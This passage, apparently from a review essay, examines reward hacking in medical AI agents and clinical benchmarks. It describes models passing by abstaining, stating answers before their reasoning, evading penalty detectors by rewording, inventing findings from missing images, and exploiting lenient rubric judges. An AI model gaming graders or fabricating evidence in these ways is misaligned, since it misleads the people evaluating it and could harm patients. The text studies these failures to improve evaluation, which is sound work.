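GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o are less than five points apart overall, but GPT-4o failed on 14 of the 45 patients who needed nothing, compared with three for GPT-5.5. That difference is hard to see in an average over 508 tasks.

Mantravadi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are better at abstaining than at acting. The scores fit this conclusion, but they don't necessarily show that the models are cautious. A model can pass a no-action case mostly by not ordering anything, while an action case requires it to find the right value and then get the dose, code and format right. All six models scored 0% on averaging a patient's heart rate, a task in which Chen, Postelnik and colleagues had already seen sound answers fail because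 of their format.

The required response format explains most of Claude's low score. The official test software requires each action to be a plain-text web request in a particular style, and it rejected 443 of Claude's 554 responses. Claude's 27.6% score is therefore a very poor measure of its ability to apply a potassium threshold. GPT-5.5's score also depended on the interface, but it did better with the official software. It passed 78.7% of tasks there, but only about 16% of the training tasks when Mantravadi and colleagues ran it through the tool-calling interface they used for their own agent.

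### Why training still gained little

Closing the shortcut did not produce a good agent. Mantravadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 401 of the repaired tasks, going through them once. Its pass rate on the other 107 tasks, with four attempts at each, rose from 16.6% to 18.2%, or about seven more passes in 428 attempts. A net five of those seven came from one task type, averaging blood glucose readings, where the agent learned which code the record system uses for glucose.

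They give two reasons for the small gain. The untrained model never passed ten of the 19 task types in the test, so training had no successes there to reinforce. Some orders also need an exact code that the agent can't work out. For example, an order for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, fails without the right code. Every wrong code loses the same 0.15, so a failed attempt doesn't help the agent find the right one. Supervised training on worked examples, which contain the codes, reached 34.1%.

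The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. If half the task types had given no signal, about half the groups should have contained identical rewards, but only about one in five did. The partial credit and penalties must have produced different rewards in many groups where no rollout passed, without leading the agent to a correct order. The point about codes is also weaker than it looks. Mantravadi and colleagues write that leading models score 0% on naloxone because they lack the code, but their results table shows GPT-5.5 and Gemini passing all 20 cases.

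More importantly for reward hacking, they did not measure the trained agent's pass rates on action and no-action cases separately. Their experiment is good evidence that an agent trained on a skewed benchmark can learn to do nothing, but it does not show whether an agent trained on the repaired benchmark learns when to act.

### Steps the grader cannot see

An agent that does place an order can still skip other steps. *ART* (2026), which tests agents within MedAgentBench's framework, gives the example of an agent that filters results by the wrong dates but happens to retrieve the right value. A grader that compares only the final value passes this agent.

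Checking that an order went through is another step that doesn't raise an agent's score. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, read MedAgentBench's code and found that the system returns the message "executed successfully" but never writes the order to the record. Jiang and colleagues had disclosed this simplification in their paper, but the agent is given no indication of it. For the 150 tasks that involve an order, the graders inspect the request the agent sent and never read the record afterwards. An agent that looked for its order in the record would find nothing and would get the same score as an agent that never checked. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), an order does change the record, so a later check can find it.

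### Answering without reasoning

Medical exam questions make it even easier to skip the work, because only the answer's letter is graded. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 questions from US medical licensing exams. The model had to write its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another. It scored 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the format. The content of the reasoning didn't affect the score.

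The model first learned the format and reasoned at length, then more concisely. Next, it began to state the answer at the start of the reasoning section and justify it briefly afterward. Later, it went through the options one by one before the reasoning section and put only its conclusion inside. By the end, it had mostly moved its reasoning back into that section, though it still sometimes stated the answer early.

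Zhang and colleagues call both habits reward hacking. The term fits the early answers better, because a justification written after the answer may have played no part in choosing it. A model that reasons through every option in the wrong place has still reasoned, though it has broken a formatting rule.

The reward doesn't penalise length, so it isn't clear why training favoured early answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a short list of options makes it easy to guess the right letter without reasoning, and that training then reinforces the samples that did so. When they tried to penalise early answers, the model worded them differently. Deducting points for wrong answers made early answers more common. The model still improved, and on health questions from a different benchmark it was about eight points more accurate than a model trained only to produce the answer.

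### Penalties for skipped reasoning

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, designed penalties for these two habits. Their reward is

R = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × early answer − 0.3 × text in the wrong place.

The correctness score is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both are wrong. The published formula gives no value for a right answer in the wrong format, which is odd because a successful shortcut of this kind produces that combination.

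To detect an early answer, a separate model converts the reasoning section and stock phrases such as "the correct answer is" into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If the reasoning is similar enough to one of the phrases, the similarity becomes the penalty. The other penalty is a fixed amount for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

Suppose a bare answer has a similarity of 0.8. The penalty is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, whether the answer is right or wrong. When the detector works, this is easily large enough, because skipping the reasoning would have to raise accuracy by more than 40 percentage points to outweigh it. The main weakness is the detector, which might miss a bare answer if a few sentences of medical filler made it less similar to a stock phrase. Zhang and colleagues' model had already avoided one penalty by rewording. The detector could also penalise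 genuine reasoning that is short and ends by naming the answer.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two small models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 from the same exam and 200 from another source. The hacking rate is the share of responses that set off either detector.

| Model and training | Same exam: accuracy | Same exam: hacking rate | Other source: accuracy | Other source: hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
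| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned with penalties | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, untrained | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, fine-tuned with penalties | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

Qwen's starting hacking rate of 0.60 is not a fair baseline for judging the penalties, because the model had not yet trained on this reward and can't have learned the habit from it. Its accuracy of 0.10 was well below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably failing to produce a readable answer at all. The fairer comparison is between the two fine-tuned versions, where the rate was 0.23 without the penalties and 0.05 with them. For Llama, the penalties halved the rate on the familiar exam but left it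 higher than before any training. On the other source, the penalised version had the lowest accuracy and the highest hacking rate of the three.

The hacking rate also comes from the same kind of detector as the penalties, so a lower rate shows that the model learned to avoid setting off the detector, not that it reasoned more. Tarek and Beheshti had two other language models judge the penalised Llama's responses, but the correlation between the two judges' scores was 0.00 for reward hacking and 0.055 for reasoning quality. Human readers preferred the penalised Llama's responses to the untrained version's by 74 choices to 25, with the rest undecided. The readers had no clinical training, though, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of fine-tuning.

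A cruder rule requires only that some reasoning be present. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained general tool-using agents to behave safely and deducted 0.6 if the reasoning in the final response was empty. They worried that an agent would drop its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. The rule prevents an agent from leaving the reasoning empty, but any single sentence satisfies it.

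### What a reasoning trace shows

All these penalties depend on the assumption that a model uses the reasoning it writes out. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested this assumption on 14 models by changing clinical details in exam questions. One question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

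In the models whose reasoning Xu and colleagues could read, 72.9% of such edits were reflected in neither the reasoning nor the answer. They also corrupted the written reasoning and had the models continue from it, which left accuracy unchanged. Asking for no reasoning did not reduce accuracy either.

The 72.9% is not conclusive evidence of poor reasoning. Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, so keeping it was usually reasonable. Good reasoning can also leave out a detail that doesn't matter, such as the patient's sex in a question about altitude. The experiments with corrupted and missing reasoning are stronger evidence, because they show that the models could reach their answers without the reasoning text. However, most of the models were small, and the reasoning of the three commercial ones was hidden, so these results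 may not apply to larger models on harder problems.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a related experiment in which Afolabi and colleagues removed one reasoning step at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the model's prediction, and they improved it about as often as they harmed it. The other 90% of steps may still have contributed, because when two steps support the same conclusion, removing only one may not change the prediction, while removing both would.

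So a visible trace is weak evidence that the model reasoned, and rewarding the model for producing one mostly yields more text. A better test is to change the case and see whether the decision changes. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for general agents, pairs tasks that call for an action with tasks that call for restraint and counts how often an agent passes both. The agent must also state that it is abstaining, so it fails if it stops without saying so.

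In a simulated record system, a pair could be two copies of the same patient's chart, one with a potassium of 2.8 and the other with 4.2. A null agent fails the first, and an agent that always places an order fails the second. An agent that writes a convincing paragraph about potassium but ignores the value could get both right only by luck, with a one in four chance if it guessed at random on each chart.

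## Correct diagnoses reached without the evidence

An agent that skips the work-up can still do better than guessing at random among thousands of diseases, which would almost never produce the right diagnosis. It may remember the case from a published report, pick up a cue in the opening complaint, name a common disease, or invent the finding it needs. A scorer that checks only the diagnosis gives full marks for a correct one, however the agent reached it.

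### How an unsupported diagnosis comes out right

Published cases are convenient for a simulated clinic because they include the diagnosis. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built the clinic in *TrustMed-RL* from rare-disease reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers that are probably in language models' training data. Their agent can search the literature during a case, so they removed each case's source report from the search results. This prevents the agent from looking up the diagnosis, though a model trained on the report could still recall it.

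A model can also answer correctly by recalling test material from its training. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that models became significantly more accurate when the prompt merely named the dataset. They suspect that the models had learned the dataset's patterns, and some of its test questions, from public training data.

The cues models guess from can be very slight. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports a five-question test on low back pain. Three questions asked the models only to interpret CT or MRI images, and the models averaged 1.70 out of 4 on these. In some cases they seemed to guess from the words "low back pain" in the prompt and from spinal-level labels still visible on the images. The test is too small to establish how common such guessing is.

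An agent can do well even without a cue of that kind by relying on base rates and always naming the most common disease behind a complaint. An agent that orders the flu vaccine for everyone can do well in the same way.

An agent can also make up the evidence. Asadi and colleagues asked models about images without supplying them, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When Gemini-3-Pro was asked to diagnose non-existent scans, ECGs and skin photos, heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common answers. In a clinic, a failed image upload could lead to the same kind of made-up findings without anyone noticing.

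Models can also give correct answers based on invented or misread findings. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* tested GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, on a medical journal's picture quiz. GPT-4V chose the right option 81.6% of the time, but its explanation was flawed in 35.5% of those cases, most often because it had misunderstood the image.

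Suppose three agents diagnose a heart attack in the same patient. One has read the ECG, another has relied on the patient's age and chest pain, and the third has described an ECG that never loaded. All three are right, and testing them on more patients like this one won't distinguish them. Their diagnoses would differ only for a patient with the same complaint and a normal ECG. *HealthAgentBench*, a suite of 54 healthcare tasks, reports a single final success rate, about 42% for its best agent, Codex GPT-5.5. That rate can't show how many of the successes the agent reached without reading the evidence.

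### Taking the image away

The simplest way to find out whether a model used a piece of evidence is to withhold it. Asadi and colleagues asked four models the same questions with and without the images, and didn't tell the models when the images were missing. Across six benchmarks, accuracy without the images was on average 70% to 80% of accuracy with them, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end of the range.

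This ratio overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 75% with images and flipped a coin without them would keep 67%. Two of the other medical benchmarks have five options per question. For these, the last column subtracts the 20% that guessing would earn from both scores before dividing:

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
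|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA: GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Without the images, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro kept more than half of their above-chance accuracy, so the text of these questions reveals a lot about the answers. Some questions include a written case history that may be enough to determine the answer, and a model isn't at fault for answering those correctly without the image. It is a mistake, though, to treat the score as a measure of skill with images.

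Gemini-3-Pro, the most accurate of the three, kept much less of its score without the images. Either it relied more on them, or it more often noticed that they were missing and declined to answer. One of the paper's main claims is that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them, but on MicroVQA Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. These figures come from a later step of the study and may belong to a separate run, but the claim looks too strong. All the models date from 2025, and if the best of them already behaved differently, the averages are a poor guide to current models.

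A text-only model provides clearer evidence. Asadi and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on about 573,000 questions about chest X-rays from a benchmark called ReXVQA, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original model predates the benchmark by a year, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and their options are written.

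This shows that training on correct answers can teach a model to exploit regularities in the questions that reveal those answers. Reinforcement learning on the same questions would reward the same behavior. It doesn't show that the leading models exploit these regularities, since they may never have trained on these questions.

Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. On MicroVQA this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. The deletion itself explains part of the fall. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one of them would be right on 49% of the questions, so the method would delete about half of the questions that do require the image. The remaining questions are disproportionately ones whose text misleads these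 particular models. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaned set can only be used to compare the models used to clean it. The 15.4% is therefore not a measure of how well GPT-5.1 reads microscope images.

Other exams leak fewer answers. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on Spain's January 2026 exams for specialty training. The models came out before the exams, so they can't have memorised the questions, yet the best configuration scored 94.8%. A program that used only surface features of the questions got 34.4% right, about the same as always choosing the longest option.

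On these exams, the odds of a correct answer were about a third as high for questions shown with their image as for other questions, and about a ninth as high when García-Hidalgo withheld the image. A model that gets 95% of the other questions right would therefore get about 86% right with the image and 68% without it, which is still a high score. The difference between 86% and 68% is a fair estimate of the image's value only if both groups of questions were equally hard.

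Altering the evidence, as Xu and colleagues did with exam questions, is a harder test than removing it, because a model may notice that an image is missing but has to read a changed finding to respond to it. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* alters only those MedQA medical exam questions that a model has already answered correctly, which avoids blaming the alteration for errors the model would have made anyway. But some of the first answers were lucky, and a few of those would turn wrong on a second attempt at the unaltered question. Asking each original question twice would show how many answers change from right to wrong without any alteration.

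All these tests give the model the evidence, but an agent in a simulated clinic has to gather it, and the action log records whether the agent did so.

### Requiring half of the findings

Zhan and colleagues' simulated clinic divides each case into an interview and a work-up. A language model turned each published report into facts the patient can tell and findings the agent must uncover, leaving out the diagnosis. The agent can ask up to ten questions. It then has up to twenty turns to examine the patient, order any of 42 tests, consult eight specialist departments or search the literature. Ordering a scan returns only the image, so the agent must also consult the right department to get the written report. The agent can commit to a diagnosis at any point, even during the interview, or defer to a human.

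Zhan and colleagues' agent is an eight-billion-parameter model trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The reward for a correct diagnosis is higher when the agent has obtained more of the specialist reports. The main version uses GiGPO, a method related to GRPO that also compares individual steps. They tested the agent on 2,500 cases and calculated two scores. Ordinary accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent names the right disease. The stricter score also requires the agent to have received the findings of at least half of the tests on file. The last column of the table gives the average share of all findings on file that each model obtained.

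| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with at least half the findings | Findings obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 43.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 25.7% | 53.5% |
| TrustMed-RL (GiGPO) | 37.1% | 32.5% | 73.2% |
| TrustMed-RL (GRPO) | 34.5% | 30.8% | 73.9% |
| After worked examples only | 24.7% | 18.8% | 57.1% |
| Untrained model | 16.3% | 6.6% | 30.8% |

The main agent diagnosed about 930 cases correctly, but in about 115 of them it had less than half of the findings. GPT-4o diagnosed about 950 correctly, including about 305 with less than half of the findings. The two are less than a point apart on ordinary accuracy, but the main agent, the smaller model, leads by 6.8 points on the stricter score, which excludes these cases. The untrained model lost well over half of its correct diagnoses on the stricter score.

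A lost case doesn't necessarily mean the agent took a shortcut, though. About 48 of the 2,500 cases seem to have no test findings on file and fail the rule automatically, which probably accounts for 0.7 points of the main agent's 4.6-point drop. The rule also treats every test as equally important. If a case has four tests and a biopsy alone would settle the diagnosis, an agent that orders only the biopsy has a quarter of the findings and fails, while an agent that collects the other three and guesses correctly will pass.

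There are also two reasons to partly discount the smaller agent's lead over GPT-4o. First, the smaller agent had trained in this clinic with a reward for obtaining reports, which is close to what the stricter score measures, while GPT-4o had never trained there. Second, both scores in the table accept a diagnosis that identifies the disease but omits or misstates a detail such as its subtype or cause. If the diagnosis has to match in full, GPT-4o leads by 20.8% to 15.3% on ordinary accuracy and by 14.3% to 13.5% with the evidence rule.

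Some of the extra investigation produced little new information. Reinforcement learning raised the number of work-up turns from 10.2 to 17.8 per case, close to the limit of twenty, but the number of actions that revealed anything new about the patient rose only from 7.7 to 8.5. Literature searches account for part of the difference, since they reveal nothing about the patient and became much more common. But GPT-5 also averaged 8.5 actions that revealed something new, in only 12.8 work-up turns.

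The most worrying result is that, after reinforcement learning, the agent collected more evidence but was worse at noticing when an image belonged to a different examination. In separate episodes, Zhan and colleagues replaced an image the agent had ordered with one of the wrong type or the wrong part of the body. The agent caught 92.2% of the wrong types before training and 82.2% afterwards. For wrong body parts, the rate fell from 73.3% to 52.6%. GPT-5 caught 97.8% and 88.7%. The agent's false alarm rate also fell, from 3.9% to 2.2%, which suggests that it had become more likely to accept any image it received. Zhan and colleagues think the way they trained this check may be to blame. They also warn that the agents did not all see the same swapped images, because the swaps depended on what each agent ordered.

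On two versions of AgentClinic, a simulator it wasn't trained in, the trained agent was more accurate than the untrained model, scoring 62.2% against 53.6% on one and 26.2% against 21.4% on the other. It must have learned more than the quirks of its training simulator, but these scores don't show how it reached its diagnoses.

### What physicians saw in the accepted cases

An agent may not use a report that is in the record, so Zhan and colleagues asked two senior physicians to read 200 trajectories and score them out of 5. The physicians gave a 4 or 5 for interpreting findings in 79% of the trajectories, for using evidence and revising the diagnosis in 72%, and for grounding the diagnosis in evidence in 83%. All three scores were at least 4 in 67% of the trajectories.

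All 200 trajectories had passed the automatic check of the diagnosis, so the physicians saw none of the cases the agent got wrong, which are the majority. If the sample is typical of the correct cases, about 25% of all cases (0.371 × 0.67) have both a correct diagnosis and good marks on all three scales. A third of the correct diagnoses fell short on at least one scale, more than the 12% that fail the rule about half the findings.

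Selecting only correct cases probably also made the reasoning look better than it was. Readers tend to rate a muddled argument more highly when they know its conclusion is right, and these readers could expect the diagnoses to be correct. A mixed sample of right and wrong diagnoses, with the outcome hidden, would have avoided this. The review also covered no other agent, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning improved the reasoning.

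### Forbidden shortcuts in hospital records

An evaluator can specify which shortcuts invalidate an answer, rather than count findings. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) does this for 25 clinical questions, each applied to 30 real patients' hospital records. The agent searches the record and answers yes or no, or declares the case undecidable because data are missing or the evidence supports more than one reading. A board of clinicians defined the prohibited shortcuts for each question, and the full log of searches and calculations shows whether an agent took one.

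One patient with cirrhosis arrived confused. Confusion in liver failure usually has a trigger, and the question was whether the record established it. The patient had stopped taking the relevant medicine and had abnormal electrolytes and injured kidneys, all plausible triggers. The patient also had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had sampled for infection, the most dangerous possibility. The defensible answer was that data were missing, but thirteen of the sixteen systems gave a firm answer, some with 100% confidence. Seven ruled out infection based on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which tests the fluid.

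That answer was wrong, so checking accuracy would have been enough to catch it. Chatrath and colleagues looked for shortcuts that end in a correct answer by counting a correct verdict only if the agent had broken none of the rules. This lowered every system's score by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Gemini-3.1-Pro fell from 72.7% to 57.9%, meaning about one in five of its correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut, and it dropped from among the leaders to below nearly all the Claude and Codex systems.

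For this purpose the measure is better than a count of findings, because clinicians decided in advance what each question required. But the score is too harsh when an agent breaks a rule and still has enough other evidence for its verdict, and it misses shortcuts that the board didn't foresee. The reference verdicts also come from three AI systems rather than directly from clinicians. They matched independent clinical judgement in 91% of the sampled cases with a definite label, so some of the errors in the ranking will be errors in the reference.

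Chatrath and colleagues published these results in August 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. The study's data give little reason to expect more thinking time to solve the problem, since raising the reasoning effort from low to high changed accuracy by only 0.7 points. When the record called for deferral, the systems gave a firm verdict in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases. Needless deferrals were less common, at 7.3% to 16.5%.

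Checking whether an agent gives the same diagnosis over several runs is no substitute for inspecting its work, because an agent that goes by the opening complaint, or remembers the published case, will give the same answer each time. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, ran an agent five times on each of 551 simulated encounters built from hospital records. Agreement between the runs was the best of their eight signals of a correct diagnosis. About half the cases had at least 90% consistency, and the agent was right in 98.9% of those. That is useful for deciding which cases a doctor should review.

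## Collecting rubric points without making the right decision

An agent can get the final decision wrong and still collect most of the points on a rubric that also covers the history, the warning signs and the advice. This limits how well rubrics can deal with agents that guess the diagnosis. Sometimes the rubric gives too many points for things that matter little, and sometimes the LLM judge credits things the answer doesn't contain. A more careful judge will catch missing content, but it won't correct a badly designed rubric.

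The best evidence on both faults comes from single written answers to health questions, where the model can't question the patient or order a test.

### How easy points make up for a missed decision

The usual rubric reward is a weighted sum. Each criterion has a weight w, and the judge gives it a score s of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. With m criteria, the reward is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights),

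limited to between 0 and 1. Criteria that describe something to avoid have negative weights.

In a training example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), someone who has been in a car accident asks what could be causing their neck and abdominal pain. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing urgent warning signs is worth 10 points. Stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the person has just told the model, is worth 8, and describing whiplash or neck strain as a common injury is worth 7. An answer that makes those two easy statements but leaves out the warning signs scores 5 points more than one that lists the warning signs but leaves out both statements. The criteria about recognizing an emergency add up to 59 points, so an answer that fails all of them can still score 174 out of 233, or 75%.

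This is called compensation. In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds the same amount whatever else the answer gets wrong. A model that often misjudges urgency but can always mention whiplash will raise its score more reliably by mentioning whiplash. GRPO can make this worse because, if every answer in a group misses the emergency, training reinforces whichever one scored the most points on easier criteria.

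Under Liévin and colleagues' reward, an agent that names the right disease but scores zero for management can still get 2 of the 3 points for the whole episode if it does everything else well and avoids the penalties.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. It then tested the model on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and calculated two scores. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on, which test whether the answer gets the decision right for the person, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

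Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 after training, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that the model had improved. Appropriateness also fell in the eight-billion-parameter version, from 62.5 to 29.5.

In one of the trained model's answers, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words. A judge that checks only whether the answer mentions 911 would still give it the point. Another user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both applicable physician criteria. One required emergency advice that the reader can't miss, and the other required the model to find out the missing context or give advice for each likely situation. An agent in a simulated clinic could have asked how old the baby was.

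A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned both scores, rather than physicians. In a separate check, it agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). It did worse on the criteria for complex responses, at 0.45 against 0.57. Appropriateness also fell when other models were the judge, but by different amounts. With Doubao-lite, which is from the same model family as the judge that supplied the training reward, it fell only 8.2 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. With GPT-5.6-luna, it fell 19.3 points, from 33.7 to 14.4.

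Two of the judges also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. The decline is therefore well supported, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

### Editing answers before any training

If the reward itself encourages this behavior, the effect should be visible without training a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions, edited them in ways that imitate what trained models do, and rescored them. The table shows the average change in the weighted-sum reward, in points out of 100.

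| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Add correct material that no criterion asked for | +22.7 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |

Rewording changes the score by about one point, so the changes for the needless test and the deleted advice are too small to distinguish from noise in the judging. The increase from naming an item is clearly larger than that noise. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops its key advice and names one extra item gains 6.4 points.

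The result for the needless test is easy to explain because no criterion penalizes it, but the result for deleted advice is less clear. If the deletion made an answer fail a criterion worth 10 of 233 points, its score out of 100 would drop by about 4 points, so many of these answers had probably either failed the criterion already or repeated the advice elsewhere. Deleting the advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points under ProRubric, the paper's method of grouping criteria so that an answer has to meet several of them together. This edit is therefore weak evidence against the weighted sum in particular.

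In the paper's edits, adding substance raised the score by 22.7, three times as much as naming an item. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that the reward favors recognizable terms over substance. The gain is also odd because no criterion required the added material. Either the material happened to meet some of the criteria, or the judge credited it by mistake. In both cases, the reward encourages the model to keep adding text.

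### Whether length is to blame

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that making the trained model's answers shorter barely changed their appropriateness. The paper tested length because these answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's, and some of the physician criteria penalize buried advice. Halving the maximum response length during training made the answers 42% shorter. The table compares this run with three others and the untrained model.

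| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average characters | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 10,700 | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The last row is the best evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. When the judge read the same checklist and gave one overall mark, the answers were almost as long, but appropriateness was nearly 11 points higher.

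But the experiment doesn't entirely rule out length as a cause. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, which may be long enough to make a referral easy to miss. The only weighted-sum run in the table with answers close to the original length kept most of its appropriateness. The paper attributes this to the model having learned very little, and the small gain in coverage supports that. No run combined the weighted sum, a substantial gain in coverage and answers of about 3,000 characters, so we can't tell how such a model would have scored.

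Another possible fix is to give the important criteria more weight. The paper tripled the weight of the criteria tagged as critical, which were 13.5% of the total, and gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria. If all criteria had started with equal weight, this would have raised the critical criteria's share of the available points from 13.5% to about 38%. Appropriateness fell slightly, to 25.3, probably because the training judge credited a referral wherever it appeared, so a higher weight did not reward the model for moving it to the top.

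### Credit for content that isn't there

The judge's mistakes may explain some of the gap between coverage and appropriateness. Before training, Doubao-lite passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 27.5% of the physician criteria. After training, this rose to about 45%. The model seems to have learned to write answers that satisfy one family of judges in particular.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this fault directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical rubrics with each of two judges, which they call verifiers: a weak one, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They kept everything else the same. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which never supplied the training reward, then graded the answers. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed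 with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92.1%.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge had wrongly credited only 10.3% of all criteria. Its mistakes matter much more in training because GRPO reinforces answers that score well by mistake just as it reinforces good ones.

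Some of the rise could be less worrying, because fewer easy criteria are left to meet late in training, and more of the new credits may be borderline ones on which the judge's verdict varies. But this should also have raised the strong judge's error share, which didn't rise. The weak judge's error share also rose by about 25 points when the model in training had 14 or 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

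Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, drawn from the medical runs and a matching pair of runs on science questions, and had language models sort them by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a statement on roughly the right topic.

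Suppose a criterion requires an answer to tell Wendi to stop taking lisinopril and explain why. A lenient judge might credit an answer that only says "stop taking it" or only says "lisinopril can cause swelling." The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions.

The damage also appeared on HealthBench, which a different model graded. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the weak-judge model lost 25% of its gain, but the loss is about 19% based on their own scores.

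### A stopping signal that needs no judge

A panel of three leading models is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the model in training:

1. Put the rubric in the model's prompt and sample ten answers to each question.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the model gives each answer with the rubric in the prompt.
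3. Calculate it again for the same answer with only the question in the prompt.
4. Subtract the with-rubric figure from the question-only figure, and average over all the answers.

If the two figures are −1.0 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, the gap is −0.4. A gap near zero means that a model given only the question is nearly as likely to write what it would write if it could also see the rubric.

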